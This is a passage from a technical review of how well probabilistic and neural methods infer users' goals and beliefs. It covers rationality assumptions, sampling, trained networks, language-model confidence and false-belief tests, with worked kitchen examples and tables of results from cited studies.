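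Exact inference gives calibrated probabilities only if users choose goals as the prior describes and act as the likelihood describes. The softmax likelihood depends on β, which sets how reliably the user picks the best action. Suppose the tea and the coffee are at opposite ends of the kitchen and equally probable, and a step away from the thing she wants costs one more unit of effort than a step towards it. If she has taken d more steps towards the coffee than towards the tea, the posterior is

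P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

The table shows what happens if her real β is 1 and the robot assumes 3.

| Extra steps towards the coffee | Correct probability of coffee (β = 1) | Robot's probability (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

After three extra steps, the robot will be wrong on about one morning in 21, but its probabilities imply one error in 8,100. Watching her for longer doesn't correct this overconfidence, because the robot treats every step as three times as much evidence as it really is.

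In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that the posterior concentrates on fewer explanations as the assumed rationality level, β, rises. If the user makes a choice that is Δ worse than her best option, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × Δ) under her true preferences. For a choice two units worse, this limit is 0.14 when β is 1 and 0.0025 when β is 3.

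Assuming too low a β does less harm. With β at one third, the robot would put the probability of coffee at 73% after three extra steps instead of 95%, so it would help later but still fetch the right thing. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β. Their claim that a perfectly rational user's true preferences remain the best explanation of her choice, whatever β the robot assumes, is too strong. A mild preference for coffee and a strong one lead her to the same choice, and the robot would find the strong one a better explanation even if hers is mild.

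A designer can measure β by watching the user pursue a goal the robot already knows. Ghosal and colleagues collected 20 responses this way, five for each of four known goals. In simulation, the fitted value worked about as well as the true one. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate. If the user takes the better of two steps 15 times out of 20, and the steps differ by one unit of effort, the estimate of β is ln(15/5) = 1.1, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1, which excludes 3 but includes both 0.5 and 2.

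The fitted β also helped when the simulated users had systematic biases. *Human irrationality* (2021), however, found that a wrong model of the user's irrationality does far more damage than the irrationality itself, though it kept β fixed at 10. In its example, a short-sighted user heads for a small reward because she can't see as far as the large one, and the robot concludes that the small one is nearly as valuable to her as the large one. A lower β would make the robot less sure of this, but it wouldn't account for her short sight.

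An assistant that assumes users never make mistakes has, in effect, an infinite β. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built one that recommends flights. It does exact inference over 624 possible sets of preferences, checking after each choice which sets are compatible with the flight the user picked. With simulated users who always chose consistently, 81% of its recommendations were right after five rounds. Accuracy was much lower with 500 real people, because their choices sometimes contradicted the preferences they had stated. One careless choice can permanently rule out a person's true preferences. Language models trained to imitate the exact assistant did better with real people than the assistant itself, so an approximation can be more accurate than the exact calculation when the user model is wrong.

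Leaving out the user's effort causes a different error. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen describe a woman who takes tea on two days when the coffee is harder to reach, then coffee on the day both are within reach. Counting her choices favors tea by two to one, but a model that includes effort favors coffee. The researchers found such a model more cautious than ten people in judging which of two charging stations a robot preferred, but this doesn't show that it is better calibrated. People answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers rescaled so that even the most certain answer came to 83%. The model's figure was the average inferred strength of one preference divided by the sum of both. If the strengths were known to be 6 and 4, this would give 60%, even though there would be no doubt about which station the robot preferred.

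### Goals that have no particle

A sampler uses the same user model as exact inference, so it has all of these problems and some of its own. If a goal has a prior probability of p, the chance that N independent draws from the prior all miss it is

P(missed) = (1 − p)^N

Suppose the user wants to fill a hot-water bottle on 2% of mornings. The chance that no particle includes this goal is 82% with 10 particles, 36% with 50, and 5% with 150.

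The ten-particle estimate averages 0.02 over many runs, but each run gives either zero or at least 0.10. Suppose she then takes the bottle off its hook, which is 100 times as likely under this goal as under any other. The exact posterior rises to 0.67, but the sampler gives zero in 82% of runs and at least 0.92 in the rest.

The simplest fix is to give every goal at least one particle and weight it by its prior, as SIPS did with ten per goal. With thousands of goals, this takes as much planning as exact inference. A fix that needs less computation is to estimate the total probability of the goals the sampler missed. The Good–Turing rule estimates this as the share of draws that occurred only once. If 12 of 50 independent draws are goals that came up only once, the missing goals have a total probability of about 24%, which the robot can reserve for "something else".

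### When one particle has all the weight

A particle's weight is a product of likelihoods, so small differences between particles grow quickly. If one particle out of 100 assigns each of the user's actions three times the probability that the others do, its weight relative to each of theirs triples with every action.

| Actions observed | Best particle's share of the weight | Effective sample size |
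|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 21% | 19 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 1.03 |

Weight collapse, where one explanation takes most of the weight, isn't always an error, since the evidence may favor that explanation strongly. But its share also depends on luck in the first draw. Suppose the best explanation should have had one thousandth of the prior but got one hundredth because a particle happened to land on it. After five actions, its share would be 71% when the correct share is 20%.

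Resampling can hide the collapse. After the program replaces the old particles with 100 copies of the best one, their weights are equal and the effective sample size returns to 100, although only one distinct guess remains. A designer should therefore also count distinct guesses.

Resampling too often can create confidence without evidence. Suppose five particles stand for tea and five for coffee, and the user does nothing informative. Each time the program draws ten new particles from the old ones, the split can shift at random. If p is the share for tea, the average of p × (1 − p) falls by a tenth each round, and after ten rounds it is as low as it would be for a 90–10 split. This is why programs wait to resample until the effective sample size is low.

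The designer can detect both problems by rerunning the sampler on the same actions with new random draws. If the estimated probability of coffee varies between 0.5 and 0.9 from run to run, the estimate from any single run is unreliable.

### What a trained network loses

In 2018, Cremer and colleagues divided the error of a trained network's posterior into two parts. In the notation used earlier,

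KL(q_net ‖ P) = KL(q_best ‖ P) + [KL(q_net ‖ P) − KL(q_best ‖ P)]

Here P is the exact posterior, q_net is the network's answer, and q_best is the closest answer the network's output format can express. The first term is the approximation gap, which remains however well the network learns. The bracketed term is the amortization gap.

In the kitchen example, three probabilities can express any posterior over tea, coffee and soup, so the approximation gap is zero. The hasty answer of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 fell 0.119 short of the best possible reward, and that entire shortfall is amortization gap. A larger network could reduce it. A few more optimization steps on the case at hand could too, but the user would have to wait for them.

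The approximation gap matters when a network estimates each belief separately. Suppose a flatmate left a note saying that the coffee has moved and the milk is finished. The user is equally likely to have read it and know both facts, or to have missed it and know neither. A network that estimates the two beliefs separately can't represent this correlation, and its best answer depends on the direction of the divergence that training minimizes.

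| Network's answer | From the network to the posterior | From the posterior to the network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that she knows each fact | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Certain that she knows both | 0.69 | Infinite |

The usual variational objective measures the first direction. It heavily penalizes any probability on combinations that the exact posterior rules out, such as knowing about the milk but not the coffee. Training therefore favors a network that is certain she read the note, or certain that she didn't, even when the evidence supports neither conclusion. A robot that is certain she knows won't mention that the milk is finished. Training on the log score, as Jha and colleagues did, measures the second direction and leads the network to give both possibilities some probability. *MindZero* uses the first direction but lists whole hypotheses, so it could give each case half the probability.

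Networks can also be very confident about inputs unlike their training data. Suppose a network is trained on recordings in which nobody took more than three steps towards the coffee, and it learns that each step adds 0.8 to the log-odds that the person wants coffee. After three steps, it gives a probability of 92%. If a user takes ten steps towards the coffee while pacing about on the phone, it gives 99.97%.

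### HiVAE and 3,185 destinations

Most tests of trained inference use a handful of goals, but in *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) used a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations. They simulated 100 walkers, each with their own favorite destinations, who each took 1,000 walks by the shortest route. Their network has three layers, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, and predicts the destination from the first part of a walk. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. Giving every location the same probability would score almost exactly 1.

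| Method | After 25% of the walk | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse planning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| ToMnet | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GRU (a standard recurrent network) | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| HiVAE | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

For most of the walk, the GRU did worse than giving every destination equal probability, which can happen only if a method is confident and wrong. HiVAE did far better than everything else, but its score hardly changed as the walk went on. The last stretch of a walk makes the destination nearly obvious, so a method that infers the destination from the route should improve, as inverse planning did. HiVAE may instead be recognizing routes from its training data. The same 100 walkers produced the training and test walks, and every walk followed a shortest route, so a test walk can easily repeat one from training.

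The score also doesn't show whether HiVAE is calibrated. A network that is always certain and wrong 5% of the time has a Brier score of 0.10, and so does a perfectly calibrated network that assigns about 95% probability to its best guess and spreads the rest thinly over the alternatives. The two networks would need quite different safeguards, and only a reliability curve would distinguish them.

The researchers also changed the walkers' preferences after training. They describe HiVAE's score as improving by about 0.03, but their results table shows it getting worse by that amount. The table must be right, because a Brier score can't go below zero, and the other reading would mean that a baseline that started at 0.39 improved by 1.02. HiVAE's score therefore rose from about 0.10 to 0.13, a small loss.

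### Testing a method on simulated users

Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks an inference method without needing to know what any real user wanted. To test how well a robot infers the strength of a user's preference for coffee, a designer would

1. draw a simulated user's true strength of preference from the prior,
2. simulate her actions,
3. run the inference on those actions and draw nine values from the resulting posterior,
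4. count how many of the nine are lower than the true value.

If the inference is correct, the true value and the nine draws come from the same distribution given her actions. Over many simulated users, each count from 0 to 9 should occur 10% of the time. An overconfident method produces too many 0s and 9s, because its draws cluster together and the true value often lies outside the cluster. An underconfident method produces too many counts in the middle, and a biased one too many at one end.

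A method that ignores the user's actions and draws from the prior produces even counts, so it passes this test despite being useless. The designer can catch this by ranking the true value and the draws by how well each explains the actions, since the true value will usually explain them better than random draws from the prior. A method that is too confident on some mornings and too cautious on others can also pass, because its errors can cancel out.

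The test can't detect a wrong model of the user, because that requires real users. The robot that assumed β was 3 would pass easily, since the simulated users in step 2 would also have a β of 3.

### Language models' probabilities about users

A designer can get a probability from a language model by reading the probability it assigns to the token for each answer, or by asking it to state its confidence in words. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive tasks, compares the two methods by how often confidence is higher on a right answer than on a wrong one, where chance is 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.57, while token probabilities and people's own confidence both scored 0.71. The questions weren't specifically about other minds, but the results suggest that designers should use token probabilities when they can get them.

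Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, tested token probabilities as confidence estimates using real users' reactions to comments on a Luxembourgish news site. They gave two versions of the Ministral 3 model a person's earlier likes and dislikes and asked whether that person would like the next comment. The baseline used the share of likes in the person's history.

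| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion parameters | 49.1% | 0.165 | 66% | 65% |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 53.6% | 0.200 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 billion, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 73% | 64% |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 78% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, both models were less accurate than always predicting "like", which would have been right 61% of the time. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was 20 percentage points above its accuracy. That gap accounts for its whole expected calibration error (ECE), so its miscalibration was nearly all overconfidence.

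Fine-tuning on about 57,000 reactions from other users of the site nearly eliminated the calibration error and made the probabilities more informative. Designers can't check calibration this way on every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite predicted 68.7% of the reactions correctly without fine-tuning, but its interface doesn't provide token probabilities.

Token probabilities, when available, may not measure what a designer expects. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models that had learned to imitate the exact flight assistant put more probability on their chosen flight than the exact assistant's choice probabilities did. The training target probably explains part of this. If the exact assistant calculates a 60% chance that the user wants flight 2, it recommends flight 2 every time. A model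 that imitates it perfectly will give the token "2" a probability of 100%, which is the probability of recommending flight 2, even though the probability that the user wants it is still 60%.

Training on users' choices, as Schwager and colleagues did, makes the token probabilities estimate how likely the user is to choose each option. In the flight task, however, Qiu and colleagues' Gemma 2 model was right only 61% of the time after five rounds when trained this way, compared with 76% when trained on the exact assistant's recommendations. The spread of its probabilities also followed the exact assistant's uncertainty less closely, with a correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.61. A designer could use the model trained on the exact assistant's recommendations to choose a flight, then recalibrate its probabilities before using them to decide whether to book it.

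Likes and flight choices are easy to score because users reveal them by clicking. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,174 private thoughts from 1,058 chatbot users, who noted why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to infer these thoughts from the conversation, and another language model rated how similar their guesses were to the users' notes, from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, between minimal and partial overlap. The models weren't asked how confident they were, so these ratings measure accuracy and not calibration.

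Calibration is hard to measure in a chat assistant because people don't voice all of their dissatisfaction. The private notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but the messages people sent contained only 450. If an assistant predicted complaints perfectly, its probabilities would match the messages but still miss more than half of the dissatisfaction.

Users can also be unsure of their own minds. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, asked language models to predict how uncertain people in a conversation were about its outcome. The models' predictions explained at most 7% of the variation in that uncertainty. Those models are now old, so the question should be tested again.

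A model that detects uncertainty about a preference won't necessarily act accordingly. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated conversations in which a user's preference starts clear and then becomes doubtful or changes. In one, a woman who likes savory food starts exploring bakeries. When the evidence was doubtful, human raters chose the reply that simply acted on the old preference only 8.5% of the time, and otherwise mostly wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer alternatives.

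Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, responded acceptably 83% of the time when the preference was clear, 37% when it was doubtful and 48% when it had changed. In the doubtful cases, they picked an acceptable reply from four options 82% of the time, where random choice would score 50%. When the researchers told them the right strategy, they followed it on 95% of turns. Prompting them to reason about the uncertainty first didn't reliably help. Better-calibrated probabilities would therefore not fix this unless the assistant also had a rule for acting on them.

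### Choosing the most confident model of the user

Some methods try several models of the user and keep one that gives a clear answer. *AutoToM*, for example, stops expanding its model once its confidence is high enough. Adding a relevant fact can raise confidence, but so can a model that happens to be wrong in a way that produces a clear answer.

Suppose the evidence leaves tea and coffee equally probable, but each user model has a one-in-five chance of mistakenly giving one of them a 90% probability, when it will be correct only half the time. An assistant that uses a single model is overconfident in 20% of cases where the two are equally probable. If it can try up to five models whose mistakes are independent, and stops at the first clear answer, it is overconfident in 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of those cases.

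A better approach is to average over the user models, weighting each by how well it predicted what the user did:

P(g | a) = Σ P(g | a, m) × P(m | a), where P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) × P(m)

Suppose one model assumes the user knows that the coffee has moved, and assigns tea a probability of 95%. Another allows for the possibility that she doesn't know, and assigns tea 40%. The first model gave her actual movements a probability of 0.02, and the second gave them 0.10. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, their weights are now one sixth and five sixths, and the weighted average for tea is 49%. Under the rule that favors confidence, the assistant would have used only the first model and chosen tea.

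### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

With a record of predictions and outcomes, a designer can recalibrate a method without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. In the example with the tea and coffee at opposite ends of the kitchen, T = 3 would exactly undo the mistaken β. Isotonic regression fits a curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy and never slopes downwards.

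*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) compared these corrections on a network for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor. From two seconds of data on a person's gaze, hands and surroundings in a kitchen, the network predicts which of 21 kinds of action comes next. Before correction, it was right 40% of the time, with an ECE of 0.403. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.071 and isotonic regression to 0.039, with practically no change in accuracy. The network's confidence therefore became a much better guide to when it was likely to be wrong.

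The device then acts only if the network's confidence is at least τ. Gaus and colleagues show that the share of correct actions can't be lower than τ − ε, where ε is the largest calibration error among predictions at or above the threshold. A designer can't use the overall ECE for ε, because it averages over all predictions. If 5% of predictions are above 0.9, and their accuracy is 30 percentage points below their confidence, they add just 0.015 to the ECE.

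Averaging over people can hide errors too. Suppose a network predicts coffee with 80% probability whenever someone takes out filter paper. In nine homes out of ten, the person makes coffee 88% of the time, but the tea drinker with the strainer does so only 8% of the time. The overall rate is 80%, so the network looks perfectly calibrated even though its prediction is badly wrong for her. Separate records for each user would reveal this within a week or two.

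Very high probabilities are much harder to check. To confirm with 95% confidence that a robot errs no more than once in 8,100 mornings, a designer would need about 24,000 mornings without an error, or 67 years in one home. Without a record that long, it is safer to cap the robot's confidence at a level the data can support.

| Method | Typical error | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | False certainty when users are less rational than the model assumes | Compare probabilities with what real users wanted | Fit β on tasks with known goals, and err on the low side |
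| Sampling | Zero probability for rare goals; all the weight on one lucky guess | Repeat with new random draws and count distinct guesses | Give each goal a particle, or reserve probability for missed goals |
| Trained network | Dropped alternatives; high confidence on unfamiliar inputs | Simulation-based calibration, then a reliability curve from real users | Train on the log score, then recalibrate |
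| Language model | Overconfidence; acting on doubtful preferences as if they were settled | Compare token probabilities with users' later choices, and check the replies themselves | Fine-tune on real choices, and set a rule for when to ask |
| Picking the most confident user model | Clear answers from models that fit the user badly | Check how well the chosen model predicted her actions | Average the models, weighted by fit |

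## Whether trained inference holds for unfamiliar users and situations

A network whose probabilities are well calibrated in the homes it was trained on can still be badly wrong in a new home, because it may have learned a shortcut, which is a cue that gives right answers in training without tracking the user's mental state. The shortcut fails when the cue no longer predicts that state.

Suppose a robot's network is trained on recordings in which people stopped opening the coffee cupboard only when they thought the coffee was gone. The network can learn to infer that belief from the unopened cupboard, without tracking what anyone has seen. The table compares this shortcut with a network that does track what people have seen but makes mistakes 10% of the time.

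| Does she still open the cupboard? | What she believes | In the training data? | Shortcut is right | Tracking is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The coffee is gone | Yes | 100% | 90% |
| Yes | The coffee is there | Yes | 100% | 90% |
| No, she has given up caffeine | The coffee is there | No | 0% | 90% |
| Yes, she keeps sugar there | The coffee is gone | No | 0% | 90% |

Training rewards right answers regardless of how the robot reaches them, so on these recordings it would favor the shortcut. A million more recordings of the first two kinds wouldn't change that. In use, the robot would keep assuring someone who has given up caffeine that there is plenty of coffee.

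### Walkers who think places are closed

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues, who also developed HiVAE, trained a network whose estimates of people's beliefs an engineer can read and edit. The paper's simulated walkers live on a map with 24 places, four each for classes, food, study, socializing, exercise and rest. All the places are open, but each walker has fixed preferences and may believe that some places are closed. On each trip, a walker picks an activity, chooses a place for it that they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest route there.

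The network works in three steps:

1. It estimates the walker's preferences from ten earlier walks.
2. It compares those walks with five recent ones to estimate which places the walker believes are closed. The main cue is a place that the walker used to visit and has stopped visiting.
3. It predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path so far.

The last step has no other access to the earlier walks. This restriction, which the researchers call a bottleneck, lets them change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. The simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs as training labels for 2,040 walks by 15 walkers under eight patterns of belief.

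Two further patterns were kept for testing. They are only moderately unfamiliar, since eight of their ten closures also occur in the training patterns. One pattern just combines closed study places with closed exercise places, which appeared separately in training.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on these unseen patterns, broken down by how much of the walk each method had observed. The Bayesian baseline does inverse planning, with a prior based on past visits. It is "informed" because it assumes routes are nearly the shortest possible, as they are in the simulator.

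| Method | 25% of the walk | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Informed Bayesian baseline | 24.8 | 34.0 | 48.3 | 94.4 |
| Network given only the current path | 12.5 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| Network given past walks, without belief or preference labels | 17.4 | 26.3 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| Network with the labels but no bottleneck | 16.3 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 43.6 |
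| Full network | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.9 | 51.9 |

The full network scores about as well as the baseline from halfway until three quarters of the way, then much worse. Unfamiliar beliefs are not the main reason, because the gap is also large on the familiar patterns, where the final scores were 55.6% for the network and 93.1% for the baseline. The network's final score was less than four points lower on the new patterns.

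Doering and colleagues explain that once a path is complete, only one destination is consistent with a nearly shortest route, and the baseline uses this fact. The network averages its representations of all the points on the path and receives no signal that the walk has ended. If a path has 20 points, the destination makes up only 5% of the average. On familiar patterns, the network's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 55.6% over the last tenth of the walk. This looks like an ordinary design error, and giving the network the walker's last position separately would probably fix much of it.

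The network also did as well with new walkers as with familiar ones. It identified 56.9% of their destinations from the full path under familiar belief patterns, and 55.9% under unseen ones. This is evidence of transfer, although the new walkers used the same map and followed the same rules, and the network had 15 earlier walks from each.

The benefit of the bottleneck is less certain. In a separate comparison with five training runs per model, the version without the bottleneck was right 25% of the time, compared with 20% for the full network.

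### Good predictions with poor estimates of belief

The network was much worse at identifying what walkers falsely believed. The researchers measured this with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of places the network marks as "believed closed" that the walker does believe are closed. Recall is the share of places the walker believes are closed that the network marks as such. The final F1, which combines the two, was 33%, down from a peak of 40% earlier in training. Doering and colleagues attribute the decline to training that increasingly favored predicting the destination.

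The network's F1 of 33% for places that walkers believed were closed is a small improvement on a useless rule. Walkers believe about 13.5% of places are closed, so a program that marked every place as closed would score 24%, and one that marked every place as open would score zero. The network's overall accuracy on beliefs was 76%, below the 86% it would get by always answering "open". Together, its F1 and accuracy imply that only about a quarter of the places it marked as closed were ones the walker believed closed, and that it missed more than half of the places the walker believed closed.

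When the researchers trained and tested the network on walkers with more false beliefs, its F1 on the test walks rose from 39% to 52%. They conclude that the network had struggled largely because false beliefs were rare in the original data. But a rule that marks everything as closed would also score higher on the new walks, at 46%, so the network's lead over that rule shrank from about 15 points to 6.

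Removing the belief estimates changed the network's accuracy in predicting destinations by at most one percentage point, and sometimes raised it slightly. Removing the preference estimates reduced accuracy far more. Doering and colleagues think the belief estimates mattered little here because walkers thought at most five of the 24 places were closed, so beliefs seldom affected where they went. In their view, the belief estimates are for answering questions such as "Where would she go if she thought the café was closed?"

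The network's predictions respond only weakly to changes in its estimate of a walker's beliefs and preferences. Changing the estimate halfway through a walk, so that the walker was taken to believe the true destination was closed, lowered the predicted probability of that destination by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulator walks to a place they believe is closed. Changing the estimated preferences to favor another activity raised the probability of that activity by about 13 to 34 percentage points.

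Accurate predictions of what someone will do don't prove that a network tracks beliefs. If a user has a false belief on five mornings in a hundred, a robot that ignores beliefs loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. It may lose none, since a mistaken user often does what habit predicts. To test whether the robot detects false beliefs, a designer has to score those five mornings separately, and score what the robot infers about the user's belief as well as what it predicts the user will do.

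The simulation also favors the network's most likely shortcut, which is to infer that someone who stops visiting a place believes it is closed. The walkers' preferences never change, so a stopped visit is good evidence of that belief. Real people also stop going to a café because they have changed jobs or quarreled with the owner. Doering and colleagues regard simulation as a necessary first step because recordings of real movements don't include what people believed. But their simulator can't show what the network would do when preferences change.

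### Altered stories

Language models learn from text that includes the standard psychology tests and many discussions of them, so they can give the usual answer without working out what the person in the story believes. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label and can't see inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed details that should have changed the answer, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the original one.

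| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None ("chocolate" is correct) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself thought the cat was still in the basket. A program that knows its times tables but can't work out 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply, and Ullman argues that failures like GPT-3.5's should likewise count for more than a high average.

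Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned these alterations into a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* and added stories in which the label was correct. The original set contained only false beliefs, so a model could pass by always assuming the character was mistaken. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and the researchers concluded that the models relied on shallow rules. On stories with transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time.

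However, a wrong answer to an altered story doesn't show which step failed. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added one missing step at a time to the transparent-container stories. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 20% when they stated that anyone could see inside. It rose to 40% when the character looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when she also recognized what was inside.

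Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes its contents. Two control sentences support this. Accuracy was only 27% when the added sentence said that the character recognized what the label said, so the extra text alone didn't explain the gain. It was 56% when the sentence said that she merely visualized the contents, which suggests that mentioning the contents gave part of the answer away. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful sentence, so it probably had other problems.

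Newer models pass most of these tests. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of Ullman's stories, so that models couldn't have memorized them, and tried them on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models did well except when someone moved an object in a transparent container or on top of one. All of them scored zero on those two kinds of story, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers.

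In one of the failures, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues doubt that Claude was simply repeating a pattern from its training data, and think the story is hard for a model that can't picture the room. But a model using a shortcut would also name the standard test and give the standard answer. The models date from 2025, so their successors may do better.

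In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested a broader sample of smaller models, giving 41 open-weight models 192 short passages in which someone moves another person's object. They varied whether the owner saw the move, which place the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last, so a model couldn't do well by repeating the last place. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

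Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief when a passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the". People therefore use shortcuts too, and a model that relies partly on a cue may still be able to track beliefs. But an assistant shouldn't be more likely to assume a user is mistaken just because she says "I think".

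### What the user believes and what is true

Users often tell a chat assistant what they believe, so it doesn't have to infer the belief, only keep it separate from the facts. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) asked 24 language models 13,000 questions about the difference between belief and fact. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released since GPT-4o were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user said "I believe that". With "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

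James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that she believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction she believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering. The good results for Mary suggest that the models could represent a false belief but treated the user's own as something to correct.

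Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested that explanation on ten open-weight models. They used 1,000 statements in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

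In 43% of the written reasoning that the researchers sampled, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. When it did this, it reached the right answer for only 25% of false statements, compared with 76% otherwise. The researchers then added an instruction about fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false statements.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
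|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| Vaguely remember | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| Am 80% confident | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| Seriously doubt | 69% | 61% | 81% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt corrected more than half the errors with the ordinary belief verbs. The models evidently had most of the ability and were answering a different question. This matters because an assistant that takes notes or helps a user prepare for a doctor's appointment has to record what she believes, even if it also corrects her. Banning all fact-checking would be a poor solution, because the assistant would then let her act on the mistake. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models or conversations longer than one turn.

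### How models keep beliefs apart from facts

Researchers can look for more direct evidence inside a model. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two seven-billion-parameter models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probes could distinguish what a character believed from what was true. Shifting the activity in the directions the probes had found also changed the models' answers, including on tasks the probes hadn't been trained for.

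In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how larger models, including Llama-3-70B, identify what a character in a story believes. In the stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model internally labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, and stores the three labels together at the word for the drink. When a question mentions a character and a container, the model uses their labels to look back to the right drink. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model uses an additional label to retrieve what the observing character saw.

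The researchers tested this account by copying internal activity from one story into another. In one case, the original answer was coffee and the other story's answer was tea. Copying the label that pointed to the drink made the model answer "beer", the drink in that position in the original story, as the account predicted. A model that had only memorized which answers go with which stories would not be expected to answer "beer". But the tests used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so they help explain its correct answers but don't measure how often it answers correctly.

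*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examined sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It found that models store both colors in the same general format, and that separate activity at the end of the question selects the believed color or the real one. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the activity that selects the believed color cut accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. Removing random activity of the same size had almost no effect.

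Steele and colleagues also guarded against simple shortcuts by varying which color came last and always mentioning two colors when a character had a false belief. A model with three billion parameters scored 94% on harder questions about nested beliefs when the text mentioned only one color, which it could copy as its answer, and 28% when the text mentioned two.

These experiments refute the claim that language models can only match stories to familiar tests. They are consistent with the failures with transparent containers, because a model can have a working mechanism and still fail to infer that a character saw something. The sentences about Anna state her belief outright or specify whose actions someone saw, whereas a household robot has to infer what the user saw from where the user was standing.

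### Hand-built models and real people

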